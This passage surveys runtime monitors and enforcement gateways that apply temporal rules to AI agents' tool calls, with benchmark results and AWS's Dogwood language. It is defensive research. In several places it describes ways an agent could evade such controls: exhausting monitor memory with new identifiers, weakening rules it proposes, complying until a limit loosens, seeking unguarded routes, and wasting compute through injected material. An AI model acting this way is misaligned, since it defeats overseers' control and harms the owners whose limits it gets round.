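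In dense time, a monitor cannot be trace-length independent without a further assumption, because any number of payments can fit into the last hour and a formula about "exactly an hour ago" may require storing the time of each. Ho and colleagues describe the usual remedy of assuming a maximum number of events per time unit. Their monitor splits a formula into bounded pieces and an untimed frame around them. In the stopping rule G (alarm → F_≤5 stop), the piece is "alarm → F_≤5 stop" and the frame is the requirement that the piece always holds. The monitor evaluates the pieces with a table of recent truth values and the frame with a finite automaton. Averaged over the trace, the time per event grows only in proportion to the number of subformulas in the pieces. This was the first trace-length independent procedure in dense time for a logic that includes all of MTL. It recognises only informative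 prefixes, which are roughly those that contain the reason for the verdict. A gateway can enforce the assumed maximum event rate by refusing calls that exceed it.

That maximum still affects the memory. If an agent caught in a loop makes a thousand calls a second instead of one, a monitor that stores each event in its window needs a thousand times the space. Basin, Bhatt and colleagues, in *Almost Event-Rate Independent Monitoring*, look for algorithms whose memory doesn't depend on the number of events per time unit. Rules about the past are easier to monitor this way, and *Almost Event-Rate Independent Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* reports that some earlier algorithms for past-only logics have this property. For example, if time is measured in whole seconds, a monitor can check whether an approval came between 10 and 60 seconds ago by storing one bit per second, however many approvals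 share each second.

Future operators are harder to monitor because every event needs its own verdict, which may depend on later events. If a thousand alarms go off in one second, the monitor has to produce a thousand verdicts that depend on the same later stop. *Aerial* (Basin, Krstić and Traytel) presents a tool that can avoid this backlog by reporting that the verdict at one event equals the verdict at another, then settling both later with a single answer. Its memory grows only with the logarithm of the event rate, so a thousandfold increase adds about ten bits to a stored position. The program that reads the output has to match up the verdicts.

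### One window for each user

These bounds apply to formulas without variables. Once a rule has a variable for a user or an account, the monitor needs separate state for each value, and an anchor becomes a table of all the values for which ψ was true at that time. Basin and colleagues state that, in the worst case, MonPoly needs space polynomial in the length of the log.

Bounded windows limit the table's growth, because the monitor can delete an account's entry when its window is empty. Under a rule such as "the user has at some point consented", the monitor can never delete an entry, so the table grows with every new user for as long as the monitor runs. An agent that can create accounts or supply its own identifiers can then exhaust the monitor's memory, even if every action complies. A gateway can prevent this by limiting the number of new identifiers per hour. This limit is itself a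 rule without a variable and needs only one window.

### Approximate counts

For very large limits, even a list of timestamps can be too long. Mayur Datar, Aristides Gionis, Piotr Indyk and Rajeev Motwani introduced a compact alternative in 2002, the *exponential histogram*. It groups events by 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and records only each group's size and the time of its newest event. A new event starts as a group of one. When there are more than m groups of some size, the algorithm merges the two oldest groups of that size into one group of twice the size. It deletes a group when its newest event leaves the window.

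Only the oldest group, of size S, may contain events that are already outside the window. A merge leaves at least m − 1 groups of each smaller size, and the smaller sizes add up to S − 1, so at least (m − 1)(S − 1) newer events are in the window. The sum of all the group sizes exceeds the true count by at most S − 1, which is less than 1/(m − 1) of that count. With m = 11, the error is below 10 percent. For a limit of a million requests a day, S can't exceed 65,536, so there are 17 sizes and at most 187 groups to store instead of a million timestamps.

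Datar and colleagues subtract half of the oldest group, which halves the largest error but can make the estimate too low. That suits traffic statistics, but in a gateway a low estimate lets the agent exceed its limit, so the gateway should count the oldest group in full. It would then never allow more than a million requests in a day, but might start refusing them at about 909,000.

Whether an approximate count should err high or low depends on the rule. If a deployment requires at least two reviews in the past week, an overestimate would allow a deployment with only one. The approximation should therefore overcount events that a rule limits and undercount events that it requires, so that errors lead to refusals. A limit of 20 payments doesn't need an approximation.

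### Rules that need an enforcer to act

A monitor that detects every breach may still be unable to prevent breaches. For prevention, Hublet and colleagues require that, after any compliant history and any new batch of events, the monitor can keep the history compliant by suppressing some events in the batch and causing other events.

A rate limit meets this condition if the enforcer can block payments, because only a new payment, not the passage of time, can break the limit. A response deadline, however, can expire while nothing happens, so the enforcer needs the power to cause the response. Otherwise it has to block every trigger, as with the deployments that a manager had to confirm.

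In the example with the doors, one rule forbids opening a door within five time units of closing it, and another requires an open door to close before five units have passed. Suppose somebody opens door 1 at time 0, closes door 2 at time 1, and tries to open door 2 at time 5. The enforcer suppresses the last event, because door 2 closed only four units earlier, and also closes door 1. In this design the enforcer acts only when it receives an event, so if nobody had touched door 2, door 1 would have stayed open until some other event, such as a clock tick.

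No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary MFOTL rule is enforceable, even if the rule never depends on the future. Hublet and colleagues proved this from the undecidability of first-order logic. They also found a form of rule that is always enforceable and easy to recognise. Every description of a breach in this form includes a *guard*, which is either an event that the enforcer can suppress or the absence of one that it can cause. The payment is the guard in "A payment happens and 20 others happened in the past hour". The missing stop is the guard in "An alarm is five minutes old and there has been no stop", provided that the enforcer can stop the agent. Every enforceable rule is equivalent to a guarded one, so a policy language that accepts only guarded rules can still express every enforceable policy, but the policy's author may have to find the equivalent rule by hand.

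Correcting a violation of one rule can also violate another. If one rule forbids opening door 1 and another requires door 2 to be closed whenever door 1 isn't opened, suppressing the opening of door 1 triggers the second rule. The enforcer therefore rechecks the rules after every correction until no more corrections are needed. Hublet and colleagues prove that this process ends if no event can be both suppressed and caused. Otherwise the enforcer could keep adding and removing the same event forever.

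### Measured speed

The benchmark by Basin and colleagues compares an extended version of MonPoly with the database PostgreSQL and with STREAM, a system for querying data streams. They generated logs in which 500 users made five withdrawals a day on average, and tested six anti-fraud rules. They ran the tests on a desktop with a 2.67 GHz Intel Core i5 processor and 8 gigabytes of memory. The table gives running times in seconds for the longest log, which covers 2,000 days.

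| Rule for each user, unless stated otherwise | STREAM | MonPoly | PostgreSQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw at most 10,000 dollars in 31 days | 14 | 48 | 1,650 |
| The same, but only while a limit is switched on | 28 | 50 | over 3,600 |
| The same, but with a limit the user sets | failed | 101 | over 3,600 |
| Largest withdrawal in a week at most twice the 91-day average | failed | 110 | 3,458 |
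| Average number of withdrawals over all users at most 150 in 31 days | 19 | 48 | 1,650 |
| At most five unusually large withdrawals in 31 days (100 users) | 59 | 395 | 2,099 |

The first rule applies to about five million withdrawals, so MonPoly took roughly 10 microseconds for each. The last rule took about 400 microseconds per withdrawal, because the monitor has to compare every withdrawal in the window with the user's average.

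The growth in running time is more informative than the times themselves. For the first rule, a log five times as long took MonPoly five times as long, but took PostgreSQL 22 times as long. PostgreSQL treats a timestamp as one more column of data and gains nothing from the order of the events. It would also have to rerun its query on the whole database whenever new events arrived. STREAM was built to process events as they arrive and was faster than MonPoly wherever it worked. It ran out of memory on the third rule, for which Basin and colleagues had to bypass its built-in window, and it crashed on the fourth because of the maximum. MonPoly used less than 50 megabytes of memory on every rule, however long the log was, while PostgreSQL used between 400 megabytes and 4 gigabytes.

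Enforcement adds little time to monitoring. Hublet and colleagues built the enforcer EnfPoly by adding about 500 lines of code to MonPoly, and tested it on a 2.4 GHz four-core Intel Core i5 with 32 gigabytes of memory. On random rules and traces, EnfPoly took up to 50 percent longer than MonPoly took to monitor the same rules. It averaged less than 0.1 milliseconds per event, and less than 0.01 in most tests. They also turned MonPoly into an enforcer by saving its state before each step and restoring it after a violation. This version was 4 to 20 times slower than EnfPoly, mostly because of the time spent saving and loading the state.

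A second test compared EnfPoly with GREP, an enforcer for rules without data, on three rules and random traces of 50,000 positions. EnfPoly took 40 to 90 percent less time on two of the rules. On the third, GREP was up to 20 percent faster when events were frequent. EnfPoly's memory use stayed constant, whereas GREP's grew steadily with the trace. The measured times leave out communication with the monitored program, which would add to the delay in a real gateway. (Overhead inside agent frameworks is a separate measurement.)

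Even the slowest of these speeds would be enough for most agents. A thousand agents that each make one tool call a second produce a thousand events a second, and the slowest fraud rule processed about 2,500 events a second.

However, all of these logs are synthetic, and their events arrive at a steady average rate. An agent in a loop sends calls in a burst, which fills the window just when the gateway most needs to answer quickly. Averages can also hide pauses. In the fraud logs, the window moves in whole days, so about 2,500 withdrawals leave it together, and a request that arrives then may have to wait for the update. The logs also contain no events chosen to slow the monitor, but a hostile agent might slow it by spreading its actions over thousands of accounts. A gateway's owner should measure its slowest response under such loads and decide what happens to calls that arrive before it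 can answer.

Synthetic logs also don't test whether the rules are any good. A generator that draws events at random produces breaches of the formula, but not the mistakes the formula is supposed to prevent, and it never omits or mislabels an event. Real logs have at least shown that the method works at scale. Basin and colleagues used MonPoly to check data-use policies on logs from a Nokia phone study and later on 0.4 terabytes of Google's logs, which held more than 26 billion events from two years. One copy of the program couldn't handle that volume, so they divided the logs into slices and checked them in parallel. Because this was an audit after the fact, a slow answer did no harm.

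### Changing a rule while its window is open

When an owner changes a rule, a running monitor may no longer have the information the new rule needs. Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider (2026), in *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors*, determine when the monitor's stored state is enough. They consider monitors that keep separate state for each subformula, as most practical ones do. Under their criterion, if two histories leave the old monitor in equivalent states, so that no future events could reveal a difference, they must also leave the new monitor in equivalent states. Otherwise the stored state lacks something the new rule depends on.

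In their example, a public registry must notify users within 30 days of processing their data, and a new law shortens this to 15. The change is possible because the old monitor already stores the time of the earliest processing without a later notice. By the same criterion, lengthening the deadline from 15 days to 30 can fail. A 15-day monitor may record only that a notice is overdue, not whether the processing was 16 or 20 days ago. If the notice is sent eleven days later, it meets the 30-day deadline in the first case, at 27 days, and misses it in the second, at 31.

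The paper also gives an example with the same time limit and a different trigger, in which the new rule requires another notice within 30 days of each notice. The old monitor stores nothing about a notice when no processing came before it, so it can't distinguish a user who received one 30 days ago from a user who never received any. The wording of the old rule also affects whether its monitor can switch to a new one. A monitor for "Ana has approved or Ben has approved" stores the two approvals separately and can switch to a rule about Ana alone, while a monitor for the equivalent rule "somebody among Ana and Ben has approved" can't make that switch.

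Checking the criterion automatically takes exponential space in the worst case when time is counted in whole ticks, and its complexity is again non-primitive-recursive when time is dense. For rate limits, the answer is usually clear without an algorithm. A gateway that has enforced 20 payments an hour has the times of all the payments in the current hour, so it can switch to a limit of 10 or 30 in the same window. If it switches to 60 payments in 24 hours, it lacks the payment times for the other 23 hours. The agent may already have made 480 payments in the past day, but the gateway would find at most 20 and allow 40 more. To be safe without the missing history, it would have to refuse payments for up to 23 hours.

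The simplest solution is to keep a log longer than any window the owner might want, and to replay it when starting the new monitor. Hublet and colleagues treat this as the resource-intensive option, since a busy server may produce too many events to store or process again. One agent's payments need little storage or processing. At 20 an hour, a year of eight-byte timestamps takes about 1.4 megabytes. If the gateway starts with an empty window instead, the agent gets a new allowance with every policy change, which matters if anybody can trigger one, for instance by resetting a session.

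Stored data also can't settle whether a new rule applies to obligations that have already begun. Suppose the registry processes data on day 0, and on day 20 the deadline for its notice drops from 30 days to 15. Under the definition of Hublet and colleagues, the new monitor must behave as if the new rule had always applied, so the notice is already five days late when the rule changes. Lanotte instead holds that each obligation keeps the version of the rule under which it arose, so the registry has until day 30. On this view, later revisions can't change the outcome of an earlier obligation in either direction.

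For deadlines, Lanotte's reading seems fairer to those who have to meet them, and it prevents an operator from escaping a missed deadline by extending it afterwards. But if an owner tightens a rate limit because an agent is misbehaving, the payments already in the window should count against the new limit at once.

Lanotte is mainly concerned with rule revisions that an AI system proposes. A hospital's alarm rule may no longer fit after staffing changes, and a learning system could suggest new time limits from recent data. But a system that may rewrite its own rule can also remove every violation by weakening the rule. In Lanotte's design, the AI system can only propose revisions, and a separate program decides whether to accept them. The human designer fixes a protected trigger, a protected response and a range of permitted time limits. A revision can add triggers and further requirements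 on the response, but it can't remove the protected trigger or response, or set a time limit outside the permitted range.

This doesn't prevent a revision that works well on average but fails in the most important cases. Suppose a new time limit is met after 941 of 950 routine alarms but only 20 of 50 critical ones. The overall success rate is 96.1 percent, while the rate for critical alarms is 40 percent. Lanotte therefore tests each proposal on new cases that arise after its selection, and requires enough successes both overall and for the protected triggers. A further bound limits the risk of a false approval over the monitor's whole lifetime, however many revisions the AI system proposes. In the experiments, which used synthetic data, the proposing system ranked revisions by their expected overall success, had no access to the rate for protected triggers, and ran into this failure although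 nobody had designed it to.

The bound covers only the cases in the test. Extending it to later behaviour assumes that conditions stay the same after the revision takes effect. That assumption may be reasonable for a hospital ward. It is much less reasonable if the agent subject to the rule can influence the evidence, because the agent could comply carefully until the gateway adopts the looser limit and then use all of it.

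## Controlled experiments with rules on AI agents' action sequences

The speed tests of MonPoly and EnfPoly used generated logs, so they included no agent that could react when a rule blocked it. Since 2025, several research groups have placed rules between AI agents and their tools. Most of these rules concern the order of tool calls, some count calls or steps, and hardly any refer to minutes or hours.

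### A rule that counts the agent's steps

The experiment closest to metric temporal logic comes from Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*. It uses AgenticRV, a layer that passes an agent's events to several monitors and blocks a tool call if a required monitor rejects it. The example is an agent that responds to computer incidents. It collects diagnostics, saves a checkpoint of the system, repairs the fault ("remediation") and sends a report to outsiders. One monitor checks this condition at each step:

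(remediate → P_≤6 approve ∧ P_≤3 checkpoint) ∧ (report → ¬secret)

Remediation needs an approval at most six steps old and a checkpoint at most three steps old, and a report must not contain a secret. The subscripts count the monitor's steps. Attempting a tool call is one step, and completing it successfully is another. The age of an approval or checkpoint is measured from its completion, while the monitor checks remediation and reports at the attempt, before they take effect. If two other calls come between the approval and the remediation, the approval is five steps old, but a third call makes it seven steps old, which is over the limit.

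This monitor runs on Reelay, an existing tool for metric temporal logic. It does not receive the report itself, so the application has to supply whether the report contains a secret. A second monitor, an ordinary program, reads each report's text and destination but has no information about approvals.

Ferrando scripted seven paths through the workflow with 34 tool decisions in total, and ran them with each combination of monitors.

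| Monitors in use | Unsafe requests let through (out of 6) | Safe requests refused (out of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 6 | 0 |
| temporal monitor | 2 | 0 |
| report monitor | 2 | 0 |
| both together | 0 | 0 |

On its own, the temporal monitor let through a report to an unapproved destination and a secret report that the application had labelled harmless. On its own, the report monitor let through one remediation without an approval and one with a stale approval.

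This test used no language model, so it shows that the rules and the blocking work as specified, but not how often an agent would attempt an unsafe action. In four further runs, a small language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, chose the actions. The safe run finished, and the monitor blocked the intended request in each of the other three. One run per scenario is too few to estimate a rate.

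Off-by-one errors are easy to make with bounds such as "at most six", so Ferrando tested the monitor on combinations of approval ages from one to eight steps and checkpoint ages from one to five, leaving out equal ages because two events can't share a step. The monitor allowed remediation in 15 of the 35 remaining cases, exactly those where both ages were within their bounds. It also agreed with a separately written checker on all 1,554 event sequences of up to four steps, but those are too short to test the six-step bound.

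### A clock that stops when the agent does

A step clock is a form of discrete time that counts the agent's own events, so it does not advance while the agent is idle. If a manager approves a remediation on Friday evening and the agent next acts on Monday, the approval is one step old. A busy agent can take six steps in less than a second. Refused attempts also count as steps, so an agent that keeps retrying a blocked call makes its own approval expire.

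Steps may be the better measure of a checkpoint's freshness, since a checkpoint goes out of date when the agent changes the system. But an approval goes out of date because circumstances change, whether or not the agent acts. Ferrando chose the bounds of six and three only as illustrations, and notes that measuring freshness in physical time requires timestamps.

A step clock also depends on which events reach the monitor. If the agent collects diagnostics twice between the approval and the checkpoint, and an engineer filters diagnostics out of the monitor's input because no rule mentions them, the monitor counts two fewer steps between the approval and the checkpoint.

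| Event | Step, all events | Step, diagnostics filtered out |
|---|---|---|
| Approval completes | 0 | 0 |
| First diagnostics: attempt, completion | 1, 2 | |
| Second diagnostics: attempt, completion | 3, 4 | |
| Checkpoint: attempt, completion | 5, 6 | 1, 2 |
| Remediation: attempt | 7 | 3 |

When the monitor counts all events, the approval is seven steps old and the monitor blocks the remediation. Filtering the events reduces the approval's age to three steps, so the same formula allows the remediation. Logging more events makes approvals expire sooner. With timestamps, the time between the approval and the remediation would be the same with or without the diagnostics.

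Under Ferrando's general condition for a safe filter, a rule must give the same answer for any two histories that look the same after filtering. A second experiment showed that removing the identity of a task can also violate this condition. The agent needed an approval for each incident before it could report on that incident. It obtained approvals through local tools and sent reports through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside tools. Six of the eight reporting requests were unsafe. With incident numbers, the monitors decided all eight correctly. Without them, an approval for incident A allowed a report on incident B. When the temporal monitor received only the MCP events, it had no record of any approval and blocked both safe reports.

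### Attempts and completed effects

When a gateway blocks a payment, its log contains an attempt but no payment. A monitor that counts blocked attempts as completed actions can disable an agent that has done no harm. For example, if the rule G (remediate → P approve) is evaluated on attempts and the agent requests remediation without an approval, the gateway blocks the request, but the attempt stays in the trace and the formula is false from then on. If the gateway blocks every request while the formula is false, it will also block a remediation that a manager has since approved. Blocking these later requests is a mistake unless the owner wants the task to end at the first breach.

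AgenticRV's gate avoids them by checking only the condition inside G, for the current request. When the script sent a harmless report after a blocked remediation or a blocked secret report, the gate allowed it. A separate audit monitor can keep the violation on record. Restarting the monitor after each refusal would discard its history, including any approval that is still valid or revocation that should still prevent the action.

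Refused payments shouldn't count toward a rate limit. But if only completed payments count, an agent could send thirty at once, and the gateway might release them all before the first one completes. The gateway should therefore count each payment when it releases it. If a payment fails, the gateway can restore the allowance, but only when it knows that no money moved, which a timeout does not establish. Ferrando's proof that a gate prevents unsafe effects assumes that checks and effects happen one at a time, that every effect passes through the gate, and that a failed monitor leads to a refusal.

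The layer itself adds little delay. On a computer with an Apple M3 Pro chip, a guarded tool call took 298 microseconds without monitors, 574 with one and 1,167 with eight. A one-step workflow took 223 microseconds on its own and 1,333 with the layer and one monitor. These monitors answered immediately, so the figures exclude the time to evaluate a formula. Language models often take seconds to choose an action, so a delay of about a millisecond hardly matters.

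### Rules about order in customer service

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests a system called Agent-C on customer service agents. One rule requires the agent to identify a customer before it opens an order, and to check that the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C's rules can restrict the sequence of tool calls and compare the calls' arguments, their results and the data behind the tools, but the rule language has no operators for measuring time or counting. When the model proposes a call, a solver checks whether any continuation of the trace could still satisfy the rules. If none could, the model has to generate a different call.

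The tasks came from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. Kamath and colleagues used its 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and added 17 to each group in which the customer tries to obtain something the policy forbids. They compared Agent-C with an agent that had no guardrail and, for the open models, with two other guardrails: AgentSpec, which checks written rules when the agent proposes certain actions, and DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call. The table gives percentages for the 115 original retail tasks.

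| Model | Guardrail | Runs within policy | Tasks completed within policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 37.7 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100 | 80.5 |
| GPT-5 | none | 91.9 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100 | 73.6 |

Without a guardrail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 broke the policy in 7 to 8 percent of these runs and in about 30 percent of the airline runs. When retail customers made forbidden requests, Claude broke the policy in 76 percent of runs and completed the harmful request in 29 percent. With Agent-C, neither happened in any run. Both models date from 2025, so these violation rates may not apply to current models.

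The perfect score follows from the design, since Agent-C lets through only calls that satisfy the encoded policy. Its effect on task completion is more informative, because blocking calls could easily have left tasks unfinished. Completion rose in most comparisons. Part of the gain comes from how completion is scored: a task completed by breaking the policy counts as a failure, so preventing the breach cannot lower the completion rate. One exception to the gains was Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks, where completion was 38.7 percent with AgentSpec and 35.8 percent with Agent-C.

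Across all 165 ordinary tasks, completion rose with enforcement from 66.1 to 69.3 percent for Claude and from 61.0 to 64.3 percent for GPT-5, according to the ICLR 2026 conference abstract of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. The full paper's abstract reports higher rates but similar gains, from 71.8 to 75.2 percent for Claude and from 66.1 to 70.6 percent for GPT-5. With enforcement, an ordinary task took Qwen3-32B 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 seconds without a guardrail.

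### Violations spread over several calls

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checked agents' behavior against the written instructions in "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts for particular tasks. In one recorded run, an agent processed dashcam video for a self-driving car. The instructions required it to validate an intermediate estimate of the camera's motion before using it, but the agent validated only the final output. Each call it made was permissible by itself, and the violation was the missing validation call between two of them.

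VIGIL's rules mostly specify the order of events, as in "A only after B" or "no C between A and B". One form requires a response within the next ℓ events, but VIGIL can't express a deadline in minutes. Li and colleagues tested it on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which they labelled as violating their instructions. They compared it with AgentSpec, with Progent, which lists the permitted calls, and with Claude Opus 4.6, which judged each run as a whole.

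| System | Violating runs detected, of 72 | Compliant runs flagged, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL's advantage over the judge nearly disappeared on AgentDojo, a benchmark where a single call usually reveals the violation. VIGIL detected 298 violations and the judge detected 297. Checking the whole trace therefore helps mainly with rules that span several calls.

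The causes of VIGIL's errors would also affect timed rules. In one missed case, a script wrote an archive and deleted the original file without the required check in between, and none of these steps appeared in the trace. In one false alarm, the instructions restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the language model that translated them into a formal rule left out the word "bulk". The runs were recordings, so blocking an action could not affect what the agent did next or whether it finished the task.

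Li and colleagues also ran published skills with harmless stand-ins for the outside programs. VIGIL raised 44 alerts in 216 runs, and they confirmed 34 of them. They reported to NVIDIA that one of its skills set no limit on retries, so the agent kept resubmitting jobs to a GPU cluster after failures, and NVIDIA acknowledged the cost problem. VIGIL's language can cap the number of submissions in a whole run by nesting "at some earlier point", but a cap per hour would require timestamps.

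*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) used ordinary temporal logic, which can express the order of events but not the amount of time between them. One example rule requires a company to eventually pay every valid invoice, so a payment made months later still complies. Another forbids transactions above an account's daily limit. Because the logic has no measure of time and no arithmetic, "above the daily limit" has to be a single proposition, and whatever evaluates it has to add up the day's transactions.

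In their system, a labelling program makes such decisions, and the monitor then applies the formula to the labels. They tested it on agents that delivered packages in a logistics puzzle, cooked in a text game or carried out simulated science experiments. Small language models that only labelled events matched or outperformed leading models that judged whole logs. In controlled tests, language models judged less accurately when the relevant events were further apart and when there were more rules. This is a reason not to rely on a language model to remember, for example, that a manager revoked an approval thousands of events ago.

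Alamdari and colleagues also tried to prevent violations. Their system samples possible next actions to estimate how likely a violation is. If the risk is high, it can sample again, add a reminder to the prompt or switch to a safer model. They report that the system significantly reduced violation rates and largely preserved task performance. Because it relies on samples, it can still miss a violation, unlike a gate that refuses the forbidden call.

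### How agents respond to a refusal

A gate's effect on task success depends partly on what the agent does after a refusal. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) compares two responses to a violation. In the first, the gate blocks the call with a warning but lets it through if the agent repeats it unchanged. In the second, three violations of the same rule end the run. The rules constrain the order and number of calls, for instance by fixing how many times the agent must use a tool, but not their timing.

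Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on twelve types of synthetic workflow, with 360 runs per model in each setting. The tasks required between 2 and 50 calls to simple arithmetic tools. Each run was scored by the weighted share of rules it satisfied. The average score across models was 0.76 without intervention, 0.85 with warnings and 0.75 with termination. Warnings raised the scores of five models, with the largest gain for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 0.60 to 0.87. Termination lowered the scores of three models because they could no longer recover. Warnings also raised the share of correct final answers by an average of 1.9 percentage points.

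These warnings don't enforce the rules, because an agent can override them by insisting, though the agents rarely did. But the comparison suggests that a gateway should explain a refusal and let the agent continue with something else. For a time limit, the gateway could also state when the call will be allowed. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping an agent mid-transaction can do harm, for example by leaving data inconsistent.

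They also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, using the compliance score as a reward. The model's score on the full benchmark rose from 0.56 to 0.78, and its share of correct answers rose from 13 to 57 percent. Training can reduce the refusals an agent runs into, but it doesn't guarantee that it will follow the rules.

### Fifteen policies without a clock

None of these languages can directly state a limit of 20 payments an hour. That might not matter much if agents rarely need such limits, and *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that they rarely do. It presents a tool that checks an agent's workflow before deployment and can also monitor it as it runs. Xavier and colleagues wrote 15 policies for areas such as privacy, software deployment and compliance, and all 15 fit a small language with seven forms. None of the policies refers to elapsed time. Two set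 a bound in steps; one, for example, requires the agent to anonymise personal data within three steps of fetching it.

The policies draw on outside standards, including the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) and SOC 2, an auditing standard for service companies. *MENTOR* (2026), another system that filters tool calls, also uses temporal logic to specify the order of calls and what the agent must do before it finishes. Many serious failures, such as opening an order for an unidentified customer, happen because the agent acts in the wrong sequence. A simple language is also easier to learn and check.

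But the team that wrote the policies had also designed the language. Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that they were unlikely to propose requirements that did not fit it, and they picked policies so that every form would appear at least once. A formula can also match its requirement less closely than it appears to. They write "deployment requires approval" as deploy → F approve, which in their language means that an approval must come between one deployment and the next. An agent that deploys once without approval doesn't violate it. The language has no past operators, so the policy could not simply require an earlier approval.

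The kinds of policy these studies draw on do include time windows. The GDPR, as adopted in 2016, gives organisations 72 hours to report a data breach to the authorities. τ-bench's airline policy lets customers cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking. A rule language that can't express time can still handle the cancellation rule if a function in the booking system calculates the reservation's age and returns true or false. The 24-hour limit is then in ordinary program code, outside the formal rules.

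The choice of examples can also favour time windows. All six fraud rules in the MonPoly benchmark used windows of days or weeks, and its designers had built a language for such windows. Policy authors may also leave out rate limits because they expect web services to set their own quotas.

The 15 policies show that many useful rules need no clock. They provide little evidence of how often owners need one, because they don't come from a representative set of deployed agents. Xavier and colleagues call for a survey of requirements from independent deployments. Rules that only order events also don't limit how much an agent can do, so an agent that identifies the customer first and pays only approved suppliers can still empty the account.

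### Budgets that do not refill

Spending limits address this gap. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that make an agent waste paid computation. An attacker who controls material the agent reads can make it process more text or keep retrying without progress. The paper cites a study in which such attacks multiplied the cost per query by up to 658. The agent may still complete its task, so the waste can go unnoticed.

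Their defence uses a trusted host program to divide the task into fixed subtasks and give each a budget of tokens, the units of text by which model providers usually charge. Before each model call, the gateway calculates the most tokens the call could use, based on the length of the input and the maximum length of the output. It reserves that amount, then deducts what the call used once it finishes. If a subtask has 9,000 tokens left and the next call might use 10,000, the gateway can't release the call, even if it would have used only 3,000. Total use therefore can't exceed the budget, however the agent behaves.

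The design sets separate limits on the number of model and tool calls, the duration of each call, the size of tool results and the time for the whole task. It enforces the time limits with simple timeouts and an overall deadline instead of temporal formulas. A subtask that breaks off can continue only by drawing on a recovery pool, which all subtasks share and which is never refilled. Retrying or making a new plan doesn't give the agent a new budget.

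Chen and colleagues report that the design bounded token use, reduced the effect of the attacks and preserved performance on ordinary tasks. The guarantee assumes that the attacker can't alter the host or get around the gateway, and that the token counts are correct.

A fixed budget limits the loss however long people take to respond, whereas the loss under a rate limit grows with the response time. A fixed budget works well for tasks that end, but an agent that pays suppliers for years will use up any fixed budget, so somebody has to renew it. Renewing it on the first of each month turns it into a fixed-window limit, which lets the agent spend two months' budgets in quick succession, one just before the renewal and one just after.

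### Windows longer than the test runs

The ordinary tasks in the Agent-C experiment took about eight minutes each with Qwen3-32B, and Ferrando's scripted paths had about five tool decisions each. Such runs are too short for an hourly limit to fill up and free up again, or for a day's wait between approval and deployment. They do support the narrower conclusion that a gate that receives the right events can refuse a forbidden call quickly, and that agents often finish their task afterwards. This should hold for time limits too, because a timestamp is stored data like any other when the gate checks a call.

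Rules about the future may not carry over as well to agents that run indefinitely. VIGIL waits until the end of a run to check whether the agent has met its remaining obligations, and AgentLTL also defers rules about what must eventually happen. If the run never ends, that check never happens, so the agent's obligations need deadlines in measured time.

An engineer could test the gateway's side of this with little effort by moving its clock forward between scripted calls. Boundary cases like Ferrando's 35 could then cover approvals that are 23 hours and 59 minutes old, windows that span a gateway restart, and deadlines that pass while the agent is idle.

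The agent's behavior is harder to test this way. An agent that has to wait until tomorrow must put the task aside and resume it correctly, and it might look for an unguarded route instead. Over weeks, it might also learn to use its whole allowance as soon as each window allows. None of these experiments ran long enough to test for these behaviors, which would take long deployments behind a gateway that enforces time windows, such as the commercial product Dogwood.

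## A commercial gateway that enforces time windows on agents

Amazon Web Services (AWS) released the policy language Dogwood as open source in August 2026. AWS also uses it in the gateway of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its commercial service for running AI agents. There, a Dogwood policy can allow or refuse a tool call based on what the agent did in the past minutes or hours.

AWS's older policy language, Cedar, evaluates only the current request. It can cap a single payment at 500 dollars, but it treats the 24th payment the same as the first. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, Dogwood adds conditions on the agent's earlier tool calls, using time operators that AWS based on a subset of MFOTL. Dogwood's interpreter checks these conditions against the recorded history and passes each result to Cedar as another fact about the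 request. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy.

AWS warns against using the open-source interpreter to authorise real actions. Anyone who runs Dogwood independently also needs a durable event log with trustworthy timestamps and authenticated events. AWS has since announced on its Open Source Blog a local engine for Dogwood and Strands Box, an agent sandbox that uses the language.

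AWS's documentation describes what the gateway should decide for particular sequences of calls. It doesn't report tests with agents, so it is evidence of which rules an owner can write, but not of how much harm those rules prevent.

### Requests, responses and errors

AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* defines three kinds of event:

| Event | When the gateway records it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
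| request | the gateway authorises a call | the call's inputs |
| response | the tool returns successfully | the inputs and outputs |
| error | the gateway refuses a call, or the tool fails | the inputs |

A successful transfer therefore leaves a request and a response, a failed one leaves a request and an error, and a refused one leaves only an error.

The history contains only tool calls, so a manager's approval must be recorded through a tool call. In an AWS example, an agent may sell shares only if an approval tool has returned "approved" within the past hour for the same stock and number of shares. If the manager changes her mind afterwards and no tool call records the change, the gateway will still allow the sale.

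Each policy permits or forbids certain calls. The gateway refuses a call unless some policy permits it, and a policy that forbids the call overrides any that permit it. To limit transfers, an owner writes one policy that permits them and another that forbids them above the limit. The earlier calls that a rule relies on also need permission. If the gateway refuses the approval call, the history contains an error where the rule requires a response, so the sale can never go ahead.

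AWS's *Temporal policies* describes four time operators, which correspond closely to the notation used so far. Times in the formulas are in minutes.

| Dogwood | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
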